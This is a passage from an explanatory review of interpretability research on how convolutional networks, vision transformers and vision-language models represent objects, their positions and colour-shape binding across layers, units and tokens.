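The SigLIP result is only limited evidence that the model assembles a scene, because the target was 14 pixels wide, about the size of one patch. A token that contained only its own patch's colour and shape could therefore supply most of the answer. A BagNet's 33-pixel patches are large enough for that too. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also used photographs with two objects of the same kind and asked for the colour of each by position, for example the upper animal and then the lower one. An attention probe whose query came from the question got both colours right for 17% of pairs, compared with about 4% for the global vectors and 33% when the researchers supplied the location. The probe needs some information about position to choose the upper animal, but it scores each patch separately and never compares the two animals. It could succeed because the tokens record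 that one animal is above the other, or because it favours patches near the top of the picture.

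## How a scene spreads over layers and units

A layer can represent two objects at opposite ends of a room together only if it receives information about both. Such a layer comes late in a convolutional network but can be the first layer in a transformer. Within a layer, a kind of object might correspond to a single unit or to a pattern across many units.

### How soon distant regions meet

The design of a convolutional network sets an upper limit on each unit's receptive field, but the region that matters in practice is smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this smaller region in a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and bookstores. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, covered a small square of each image at each of about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation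 changed.

| Layer | Width the design allows (pixels) | Width that affected the unit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 18 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72 |

At the last pooling layer, the image region that affected a unit had only about a seventh of the area that the design allows. In this network, the fully connected layers that follow are the first to combine information from the whole image, because each of their units takes input from every position.

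For a transformer, the nearest equivalent of receptive field size is attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend across most of the image, while others attend only to nearby patches. Local attention was less pronounced when a convolutional network processed the image first, so the local heads may serve the same function as early convolutional layers.

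In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the two architectures, mostly using models trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million labelled images. They found the same mixture of local and long-range heads in the transformers' lowest layers, and only long-range heads in the highest. Large transformers trained on ImageNet alone did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and classified images much less accurately. Early local processing therefore seems useful even when the architecture doesn't require it.

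A head can have a long attention distance without getting any useful information from far away. A head that spread its attention evenly over an image 224 pixels wide would have an average distance of about 117 pixels, and it would give every patch the same average of the whole image.

Raghu and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly small changes in each input pixel affect the activation at the centre of each layer. In a ResNet, the responsive region was local and grew gradually. In a transformer, it became much more global about halfway through the layers, though the centre patch kept a strong influence because the residual stream carries it forward.

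They then compared whole layers using CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, so the ResNet needed more layers to reach comparable representations. Within the transformer's first layer, the most local heads produced the output most similar to early ResNet layers. The similarity fell steadily for heads that attended to more distant patches, which suggests that access to those patches changes what the early layers compute.

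Early and late layers differed clearly in a ResNet, whereas nearly all the layers of a transformer looked alike. Each transformer layer adds to a running vector, so neighbouring layers will look similar even if the addition is important. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the residual connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. The similarity between layers therefore doesn't show that a transformer's first layers already contain its final representation of the scene.

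The patches apparently exchange information first, and the summary token changes most later. For each token, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the running vector in the residual stream by the length of the update that the layer computed from it. A high ratio means that the token passes through almost unchanged. In the first half of a base-sized transformer, the ratio was high for the summary token and lower for the patches, and in the second half the pattern reversed.

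These models are from 2021, but in the newer DINOv2 models too, high-norm tokens emerge and the same-object signal peaks only in the middle layers or later. So a transformer can mix information from distant patches right away, but it takes many layers to group them into objects.

### How well late tokens keep their place

If a patch token takes in information from the whole image, it might lose information about its own patch. Raghu and colleagues tested this by checking, for a given token in the last block, whether images with similar values for that token also had similar pixels at a given location. Interior tokens matched their own location best. Tokens at the edge also matched other positions along the edge. The vectors at the end of a ResNet matched a broad range of locations about equally well.

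Part of the difference comes from how the networks summarize an image. A ResNet averages over all positions, while the transformers had a summary token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer to classify images from the average of its tokens, its late tokens also preserved location less well.

They also trained linear classifiers on one token at a time, with ten images per class. Near the top of the network, single vectors from the ResNet and the averaging transformer predicted the image's class well, while those from the transformer with a summary token did poorly. In the averaging transformer, one token did about as well as all of them pooled. Averaging seems to spread the class information to every token, whereas a summary token lets the patch tokens keep local information. The high-norm tokens found later are an exception, since they come to hold global information even in models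 with a summary token.

A token can still resemble its patch without recording where the patch is. Li and colleagues found that patch coordinates become harder to decode towards the last layers of DINOv2-Large. *What DINO saw* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the position-dependent components of the features become less important from layer to layer. It also describes patterns in vision transformer features that hardly depend on the image's content and resemble the output for an empty image.

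Those patterns complicate the evidence from position probes, because a probe could locate a patch from a pattern that is the same for every photograph. We would then learn about the grid but not about the scene. To represent a lamp on the left of a room, the network has to connect the position to the lamp.

### Units that respond to objects

A scene classifier is trained without object labels, but kinds of place differ mainly in the objects they contain. To find which objects mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed labelled regions from photographs one at a time, always choosing the region whose loss lowered the correct category's score least, until the network misclassified the image. Of the last versions still recognised as bedrooms, 87% kept the bed, 28% the wall and 21% the window. Of those still recognised as bookstores, 96% kept a bookcase.

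They then asked paid workers to look at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, name what the regions had in common, and mark those that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while units in later layers responded more often to objects. The place-trained network had more object units than the same architecture trained on ImageNet, even though most of ImageNet's labels are objects.

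Looking only at a unit's strongest responses can make it seem more selective than it is. A unit whose top 60 image regions all show lamps may fail to respond to most lamps, and may respond only slightly less strongly to many other things. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) questions whether such units should be called object detectors.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' judgement with a score. They ran the network on images with labelled regions for objects, parts, materials, colours and so on. For each unit k, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the area $M_k(x)$ of each image x where the unit was above it. If $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept c, the score is the overlap over the whole dataset:

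$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 4,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both. The unit's score is 1,000 / (10,000 + 4,000 − 1,000), or 7.7%. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 4%, so this one would be a lamp detector, even though nine tenths of the area it marked was not lamp.

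Even so, the units match human concepts better than they would by chance. Bau and colleagues compared them with random linear combinations of units, which can carry the same information and would match concepts equally well if the choice of axes made no difference. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary basis.

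### Removing units

Even if a unit matches lamps, the network may not use it to recognise anything. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tested whether networks use individual units by deleting them. Removing a single unit usually had little effect on overall accuracy but considerably reduced accuracy on some classes.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examines a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Deleting the four units that mattered most for telling ski resorts from other places cut the network's accuracy on that task from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of deleting the 20 most important units, and of deleting all units except those 20.

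| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All kinds of place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The evidence for one kind of place is therefore concentrated in about 4% of the layer's units, and different kinds of place depend on different groups of units.

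In this case, evidence for a category is localised in units. For example, the map of a unit that responds to lamps has high values wherever there is something like a lamp. The unit doesn't respond to the bed or the window, or to which of them the lamp is next to. Deleting it would make the network worse at recognising places with lamps, but the other maps would still show the bed and the window. The unit is one part of a code for the scene, and nobody could recover the scene from that unit alone.

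The maps contain more information together than separately. They share one grid, so a high value in the "lamp" map just above a high value in the "table" map indicates a lamp on a table. A later layer can detect this arrangement by comparing neighbouring positions across maps. The room's layout can therefore be recovered from the whole layer, even though each unit has a simple meaning. A final average over all positions can erase the layout, as with the red square and the blue circle.

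### Directions across many units

In Li and colleagues' work, the probes that combined coordinates freely did better, which is evidence that grouping information doesn't line up with single units. Objects might not line up with single units either. One reason could be superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units because features share units.

Suppose a layer with two units represents a lamp as (1, 0), a bed as (−0.5, 0.87) and a window as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes for all three, so its value alone is hard to interpret. But the dot products of the lamp's vector with the lamp, bed and window vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the lamp.

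The scheme works as long as few features are present at once. If a lamp and a bed are both present, each gives a reading of 0.5. If all three features are present, their vectors add up to (0, 0) and the information about the bedroom is lost. A patch token covers a small area and may need only a few features at a time. A single vector for a whole scene would have to hold many, so it would need many more dimensions or a more careful arrangement of the features.

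A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of feature values f, and rebuilds x from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each $d_j$ is a learned direction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ to be close to x while keeping most of the feature values at zero. There are usually several times more features than entries in x, so that each feature can be more specific than a unit.

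*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tested whether features in DINOv2 correspond to broad categories, such as "dog", which covers many breeds. None of the 61,440 original units across all layers scored above 0.75 on the study's measure of coverage, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and 593 of the same number of autoencoder features. Of those 593 features, 479 scored above 0.99. The random directions are a good control, and the comparison suggests that the autoencoders found structure that single units don't show. But only about one autoencoder feature in 830 scored above 0.75, and the coverage measure doesn't show whether a feature encodes where an object is.

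Evidence about position and objects together is more anecdotal. *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast summary from Cognitive Revolution, includes Dan Balsam's description of a method that looks for features made of several directions, which form a small subspace, instead of one. Balsam is the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire. He says that in a vision model, the feature for a rabbit has the ears in one part of its subspace and the face in another. When a wolf walks, the activations move in step with it, which Balsam interprets as the model tracking the object, its parts and its 3D position in one subspace.

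If this were true of objects in general, it would be a large step towards an integrated representation. However, the wolf's pose, its position and the appearance of its patches all change as it walks. An animation can't separate these changes or show whether the model's output depends on that subspace. A better test would move the wolf without changing its pose, then alter the activations within the subspace and check whether the model's estimate of the wolf's position changed accordingly.

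Researchers have also applied autoencoders to the tokens that seem to hold image-wide information. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that most features activate infrequently, regardless of token type. Autoencoders produce rare features by design, so this is only weak evidence that registers are more than an undifferentiated mixture.

Two autoencoders can also learn different features from the same data, and whatever an autoencoder fails to rebuild may affect the model's output. Networks with random weights can yield features that look interpretable, because images and text already have structure, so autoencoders need the same untrained-network control as probes.

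A more basic limitation for scenes is that an autoencoder usually processes one token at a time. It can list "red", "wheel" and "left side" for a patch, but whether two patches belong to the same car is a relation between tokens. Even with a perfect dictionary for every token, finding the cars would still require comparing tokens.

### The renewed case for single neurons

Superposition was a main reason researchers gave up on studying single neurons, or single channels in a convolutional network. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that giving up on them was a mistake. Cammarata had helped publish the best-known examples of neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions.

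One neuron in the convolutional image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes reduce its response. Cammarata proposes that neurons develop by generalising to neighbouring features, so their meanings are related even when the link is hard to see.

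Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and data but more modern architectural features, and judged 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The result held across versions that differed 300-fold in size. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car.

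The transformer evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do.

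Whether a neuron appears to do one job depends on what counts as one job. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still have multiple meanings. Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also accept that some neurons have genuinely separate meanings.

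Even if nearly every neuron has one meaning, a scene could still be spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss for 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

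These counts are for words and should not be applied to images. The image evidence raises the separate issue of how a network records which pose belongs to which object. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Such neurons are easy to interpret one at a time, but they separate an object's pose from its identity. A dog facing left beside a car facing right activates the same "dog", "car", "left" and "right" neurons as a dog facing right beside a car facing left. InceptionV1's feature maps can still distinguish the two scenes, because "dog" and "left" are high at the same position in only the first. A transformer can do the same only if both features are in the tokens for the dog's patches, or if something else in the network records the connection.

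## Which tokens record what features belong together

To keep a dog's pose apart from a car's, a transformer has to record somewhere which pose belongs to which object. Huang and colleagues measured how much information, in bits, the summary token and the patch tokens of DINOv2-Large each contain about which colour goes with which shape.

### Binding information

The feature code F lists which features occur in an image, and the object code O lists which objects occur. Both vary from image to image. Z is the representation under test, such as the vector of the summary token. The entropy H(O) is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out which objects an image contains. H(O|Z) is the number that remain for someone who knows Z. Binding information is the difference:

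$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show a red square and a blue circle, and the other half show a blue square and a red circle. H(O) is then 1 bit. A list of features is the same for both pictures, so it leaves the full bit of uncertainty and contains no binding information. If Z always makes one of the two pictures 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so Z contains 0.53 bits of binding information.

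Now add two more pictures, one with a red square and a red circle, and one with a blue square and a blue circle. With four equally likely pictures, H(O) is 2 bits. The list of features now identifies each new picture, because one colour is missing, and it narrows the other two down to a pair. It therefore provides 1.5 of the 2 bits without recording any pairing of colour and shape. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues also define a version conditioned on the features:

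$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

Here I(F;Z) = H(F) − H(F|Z) is the information Z contains about the feature code. The list of features scores 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, as it should.

Researchers can't compute H(O|Z) directly for a neural network, so they train a probe to estimate it. Given a representation z, the probe assigns a probability q(o|z) to each possible object code o. Its loss is the average of −log₂ q for the correct code. Huang and colleagues show that

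$$\text{loss} = H(O \mid Z) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

where p(o|z) is the true probability given the representation, and D, the relative entropy, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, so the loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty. In the 90% example, a probe that says 70% has a loss of 0.64 bits instead of 0.47, and makes Z appear to contain 0.36 bits instead of 0.53.

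H(O) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on binding information, apart from sampling error. The version conditioned on features is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it adds back the loss of a second probe that predicts the features, and a poor feature probe makes the estimate too high.

### Eighteen objects in one image

For the main test, Huang and colleagues generated a set of images called ColorShape from 8 colours and 8 shapes, which give 64 possible objects. For each image, they chose 6 colours and 6 shapes, picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape occurred, and placed the objects at random without overlap.

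Any given choice of colours and shapes allows 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 objects. The test images used 131 such choices, none of which occurred in training, so

$$H(O) = \log_2(131 \times 8{,}058{,}525{,}440) \approx 39.9 \text{ bits}$$

Of these, 7.0 bits concern which features are present, and the other 32.9 concern which colours go with which shapes. The training images contained every individual object, such as a red square, so the test shows that the probes work on new collections of objects, but not that they would work on a pairing of colour and shape that was absent from training.

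The probes predict the 64 objects one at a time, and each probe receives the correct answers for the earlier objects. These answers help, partly because every image has exactly 18 objects. Without them, the quadratic probe's loss on the summary token rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits. They don't inflate the binding information, because the calculation of H(O) already accounts for the fixed number of objects. The error reductions quoted earlier are a worse guide than the bits, because they are measured against a trivial guess that doesn't use the earlier answers.

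| Tokens and probe | Loss (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of H(O) | Share after conditioning on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens, attention probe | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

An image can contain any of about a trillion sets of objects. A loss of 20.6 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 1.6 million equally likely sets, and a loss of 3.1 bits to guessing among about nine.

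When the probes only had to list features, the best probe on the summary token recovered about 5.7 of the 7.0 bits, and the attention probe on the patch tokens recovered about 5.8. So the summary token records which colours and shapes occur about as well as the patch tokens do, but it records much less than they do about how the colours and shapes are paired.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token contains less than half of the binding information. The inequality doesn't prove this, because 19.4 bits is a lower bound and a better probe might recover more. Still, the deep network recovered only 1.5 bits more than the much smaller quadratic probe. Its loss was also nearly as high on the training images (19.9 bits), so more data probably wouldn't have helped much.

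The summary token probably has enough room for all 18 pairings, since its 1,024 numbers could easily encode 40 bits. The gap more likely exists because nothing in the training rewards the model for recording them all there.

### How one vector can hold several pairings

After conditioning on features, the linear probe recovered less than 1% of the binding information from the summary token, so a linear readout gets little more than a list of features. The quadratic probe recovered 37.9%. Most of the pairing information decoded from this token so far therefore requires multiplying parts of the vector together.

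Huang and colleagues then tried a quadratic probe that shares weights between objects. Its score for a red square is

$$\ell = (U_{\text{red}}\,x) \cdot (V_{\text{square}}\,x) + b$$

where x is the probe's input, which contains the summary token, and b is a bias. The matrix $U_{\text{red}}$ serves every red object and $V_{\text{square}}$ serves every square. This probe had a sixth of the parameters, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher.

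Such a code could work through tags. Suppose $U_{\text{red}}$ extracts the tag of whatever is red, and $V_{\text{square}}$ the tag of whatever is square. If the square's tag is (1, 0) and the circle's is (0, 1), the red-square picture gives (1, 0) · (1, 0) = 1 and the blue-square picture gives (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0. If the tags changed from image to image, a linear probe could not use them, but the product would still show whether two tags match. The experiment is compatible with tags but doesn't show that DINOv2 uses them.

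A linear probe does much better when there are only two objects. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained linear probes on a single vector per image and counted a scene as correct only if the probe ranked both objects above every absent one. On CLEVR, a set of rendered 3D shapes, the probes were right for 93% of scenes with CLIP and 92% with DINOv2. On pictures of coloured animals, they were right for 88% with CLIP and 79% with DINOv2, but also for 71% with an untrained CLIP network, so much of that success doesn't depend on training the network. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, which leaves it unclear how much of the binding information they found comes from training.

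Uselis and colleagues also found that the vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. They could therefore edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For a CLIP model on CLEVR, the edited vector was closest to that of the intended scene every time if the two original objects differed in both colour and shape, but only 38% of the time if they shared one. Objects with shared features seem to overlap in the vector, which may be why a linear probe fails with 18 objects, each of which shares its colour or shape with several others.

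Uselis and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, predicting the image vector from the colours and shapes. For objects left out of training, a probe identified the right objects from the best predictor's vectors in only 17% of scenes for CLIP and 10% for DINOv2. A formula that multiplies colour and shape vectors scored close to zero. These results are compatible with the success of the shared-weight probe, which only had to decode pairings that had appeared in its training images. The pretrained models may store familiar pairings without following a simple rule that extends to new ones. Transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch on enough combinations did follow such a rule, so the architecture allows it.

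### A whole scene or a set of well-described places

The attention probe on the patch tokens searches the image for each of the 64 possible objects in turn, so here too the probe, rather than the network, may be integrating the features.

A probe can detect a red square even if the tokens integrate little information. Suppose each token has one entry that is 1 if its own patch is red, another that is 1 if its own patch contains a square, and no information about the rest of the image. A query for "red" and "square" scores patches with both highest. The probe then averages the tokens, weighted by attention, and multiplies the two entries of the average.

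If there is a red square and it gets 97% of the attention, the attention on red patches (r) and the attention on squares (s) are both at least 0.97, so r × s is at least 0.94. If there is no red square, no token counts toward both r and s, so they add up to at most 1 and r × s is at most 0.25. A threshold between 0.25 and 0.94 therefore separates the two cases. The same method works for all 64 objects, so a set of isolated patch descriptions would yield all the binding information.

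The objection therefore seems largely right. The probe that Huang and colleagues trained nearly always attends most to the object's own patch, as expected if each object's description is stored at its own location. Michalkiewicz and colleagues got a near-perfect score from the target's own tokens, which also fits this. They found the same large gap between local and global readouts in CLIP and SigLIP 2 as in SigLIP.

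The global readouts in the experiment behaved much like feature counters. Increasing the number of distractors with the target's shape from one to three raised the accuracy of the averaged patch tokens by 28.4 points. Adding distractors with the other possible target shape lowered it by 24.9 points. The attention probe's accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.6%.

The tokens may still contain more than local information. Earlier layers may have helped work out which shape a patch belongs to, especially for objects larger than one patch. Huang and colleagues probed only the final layer, so they can't separate what attention contributed from what was already in the patch. A useful control would be the same probe on the first layer, or on a network that can't pass information between distant patches.

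The object code in this experiment also leaves out position, so a representation could score 100% without recording the layout. Because the patches form a grid, someone using the attention probe could recover the layout from which patch each query selected. That would not show whether later layers do anything similar.

The probe usually read each pairing from patches at the object, although it could have read them all from DINOv2-Large's high-norm patch tokens. This is evidence against one version of the view that a few tokens hold the scene. The experiments don't include a model with registers, so they can't show whether registers hold pairings. Drexlin and colleagues could reconstruct only blurry images from registers, which suggests that any record of pairings there would be poor. The swaps by Parodi and colleagues suggest that classification and segmentation don't need such a record.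 The giant model might be different, because its summary draws heavily on registers.

### Attention to a shared destination

When an object covers many patches, the network has to link them as well as describe each one. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) looked for these links in eight pretrained transformers. It compared pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on two objects of the same category, with equal numbers of each kind at every distance and direction. Without this matching, proximity alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO photographs. AUC is the probability that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance.

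With matching, the similarity of whole token vectors gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63, depending on the model. The best measure based on queries, keys or attention gave 0.62 to 0.81. The heads compute queries and keys from the token vectors, so those vectors must contain the information, but it takes up a small part of each one, and whole-vector similarity mostly reflects the rest. The values, which determine what a head copies, were better at indicating category than at separating individuals.

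Patches on the same object also tend to attend to the same region. The study calls the average position of the attended patches an address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{a}_{ij}\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the grid position of patch j, and $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ is the attention weight that patch i places on it, rescaled so that the weights on image patches sum to 1. A patch that gives 70% of its attention to column 3 and 30% to column 13 has its address at column 6. In DINOv2, addresses distinguished two body parts of one person from the same parts of two people with an AUC of 0.935.

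Two identical copies of a zebra had different addresses, and when one copy moved, its address moved with it. This was still true at layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2 and DINOv3, whereas Li and colleagues found that identical objects merge towards the top of the network. Both findings can be true if a few late attention heads still detect a distinction that has become weak in the tokens as a whole.

The study also edited the queries. The average key varies smoothly with position, so part of each query selects a region of the image. Changing this part shifted the chosen head's attention to another individual in DINOv2 and most of the other models. This is good evidence about what controls where the head attends, but it doesn't show that the model's final output depends on keeping the individuals apart.

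If the interpretation is right, no token needs to describe the whole zebra. Its patches would belong together because a head sends them all to the same region. This would link parts into objects while leaving the representation of the scene spread over the patches.

### More features, hidden objects and photographs

For their other datasets, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. These results show what a compressed description retains, and using the patch tokens separately would probably work much better.

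With a CLIP model, they varied the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each. The share of binding information that the probe recovered fell as these numbers grew, though more slowly than the number of possible scenes rose. With seven of each, the share was 47.7% for this model, 56.4% for a version of CLIP that takes larger images, and 41.8% for DINOv2-Large. The maximum number of objects per image also rose with the number of features, so the decline could come from more crowded images as much as from more varied features. The probe could also have recovered more bits in total even as the share fell, since there was more binding information to recover.

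To study occlusion, they rendered CLEVR scenes from five camera heights. Objects hide one another most when the camera is low. After conditioning on features, the share recovered from DINOv2-Large was 45.0% at the lowest camera height and rose to 51.1%, 53.3%, 55.4% and 58.7% at each successive height.

Part of this may have little to do with binding. If a red cube almost completely covers a grey one, the image contains little evidence of the grey cube, which limits what any network can recover. Conditioning on features doesn't fully correct for this, because other objects can still reveal that the scene contains something grey and some cube. Raising the camera also changes the apparent size and shape of the objects.

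Singal found almost no effect of occlusion on whether a probe assigns two patches to the same object. The probe initially scored 8 to 10 points higher on occluded objects, but after matching for object size the difference was 0.3 ± 0.7 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 ± 0.5 in DINOv2. Singal attributes the initial advantage to occluded objects being larger and more central. This is a little puzzling, since Singal also found lower same-object accuracy on large objects.

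The two studies need not conflict, because they measure different things. Singal's pairs come from the visible parts of an object, so two patches of a half-hidden dog can still match. Huang and colleagues ask which combinations of features exist in the scene, and the evidence needed to tell may be in a hidden part. Matching for size also removes a main effect of occlusion, which is that less of the object is visible.

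On photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with labelled objects and attributes, the models recovered between 39.9% and 47.0% after conditioning on features. These figures are less reliable than those for generated images. To estimate the entropy, Huang and colleagues assumed that objects occur independently, which isn't true in real photographs. A probe can also learn that skies are usually blue, and so pair "sky" with "blue" correctly without reading the pairing from the image.

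### Measuring binding by angles

An earlier workshop paper, *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues), proposed a geometric score based on the principal angles between the subspaces that represent different concepts. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and one in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Two different planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle between the planes.

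The workshop paper also proposed a test with pairs of images that contain the same features bound in different ways, like the pictures of the square and the circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* uses probes throughout instead of the angle score. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) gives some reason to prefer probes. It found that how evenly a model's vectors spread out in all directions did not correlate strongly with its performance on binding tests. But the angle between two concepts is a different geometric property, so the angle score might still do better.

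## Which visual tokens language models read to locate objects

Probes show what information the patch tokens contain, but not whether later parts of the model use it. Vision-language models allow a better test because their language model has to read the vectors from the vision network to answer questions about an image. Researchers can change some of those vectors and see which answers change.

A small network called the projector converts the patch tokens into vectors of the length the language model uses, often merging neighbouring patches. In Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, each resulting image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a 336-by-336-pixel image becomes a 12-by-12 grid of 144 tokens. These enter the language model as if they were words, followed by the words of the question.

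Each token in the language model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so they can't depend on it. The last token can draw on everything before it, and the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's final vector. A one-word answer therefore depends on the image only through the last token, which raises the question of whether that token contains the scene.

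### The last token as a pointer

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used images of three items in a row or a column. Three sets of generated images showed coloured squares, coloured shapes or pictures of objects, and a fourth set combined real photographs. Each question named the middle item and asked about one of its neighbours, for example the colour of the square to the left of the green square. Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B correctly answered at least 96% of the questions about the generated images, while Pixtral-12B correctly answered only 55% to 63%.

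Suppose the first image shows a red, a green and a blue square, and the question asks for the colour on the left. The second image has other colours, and its question asks for the colour on the right, which is black. Cui and colleagues used activation patching to insert the last token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, gave the following answers.

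| Layer patched | Answer | What the inserted vector contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The place, "third" |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour |

Blue is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the colour of the third square in the first image. The inserted vector must therefore have specified a position, and the model then looked up the colour there. All five models went through the same stages, though at different layers.

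An answer can pass through one token without that token storing the scene. The images used six colours, which gives 120 possible rows of three differently coloured squares. Specifying one row takes 6.9 bits, while specifying one of three places takes at most 1.6. In layers 20 to 22, the last token might also contain colours that later layers ignore, but the answer depends on the colours in the image tokens. A different question about the same image would change the place in the last token without changing the image tokens.

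Assouel and colleagues had found the same two stages in Qwen2-VL-7B with another task, in which the model completes a caption that describes all but one of the objects in an image. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between images and identified heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, that compute a position index for the object missing from the caption. Other heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, use the index to retrieve that object's features. The retrieval heads attended mainly to the object's patches, while the position heads attended to the caption's words for the previous object.

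If the retrieval heads find objects by position, changing the positions in the keys of the image tokens should make them retrieve the wrong object. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys at two places in a 2-by-2 grid. They added it to the keys of the object in one place and subtracted it from those of the object in the other. When asked for the colour of one object, the model then named the colour of the other 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of places. This worked this well only when they changed the keys from layer 21 on, and was far less effective in the earlier layers or in all layers at once.

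A weak position index seems to cause some of the errors in which models mix up the features of different objects. With 16 objects in a grid, the model named the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects had fairly distinct features, and 59% of the time when they shared more colours and shapes. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average over the easier images that had the same target position, accuracy on the harder images rose to 70%. An average over many images retains the position but little about any one scene, so this is good evidence that the improvement came from a clearer position index.

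### Object order in background tokens

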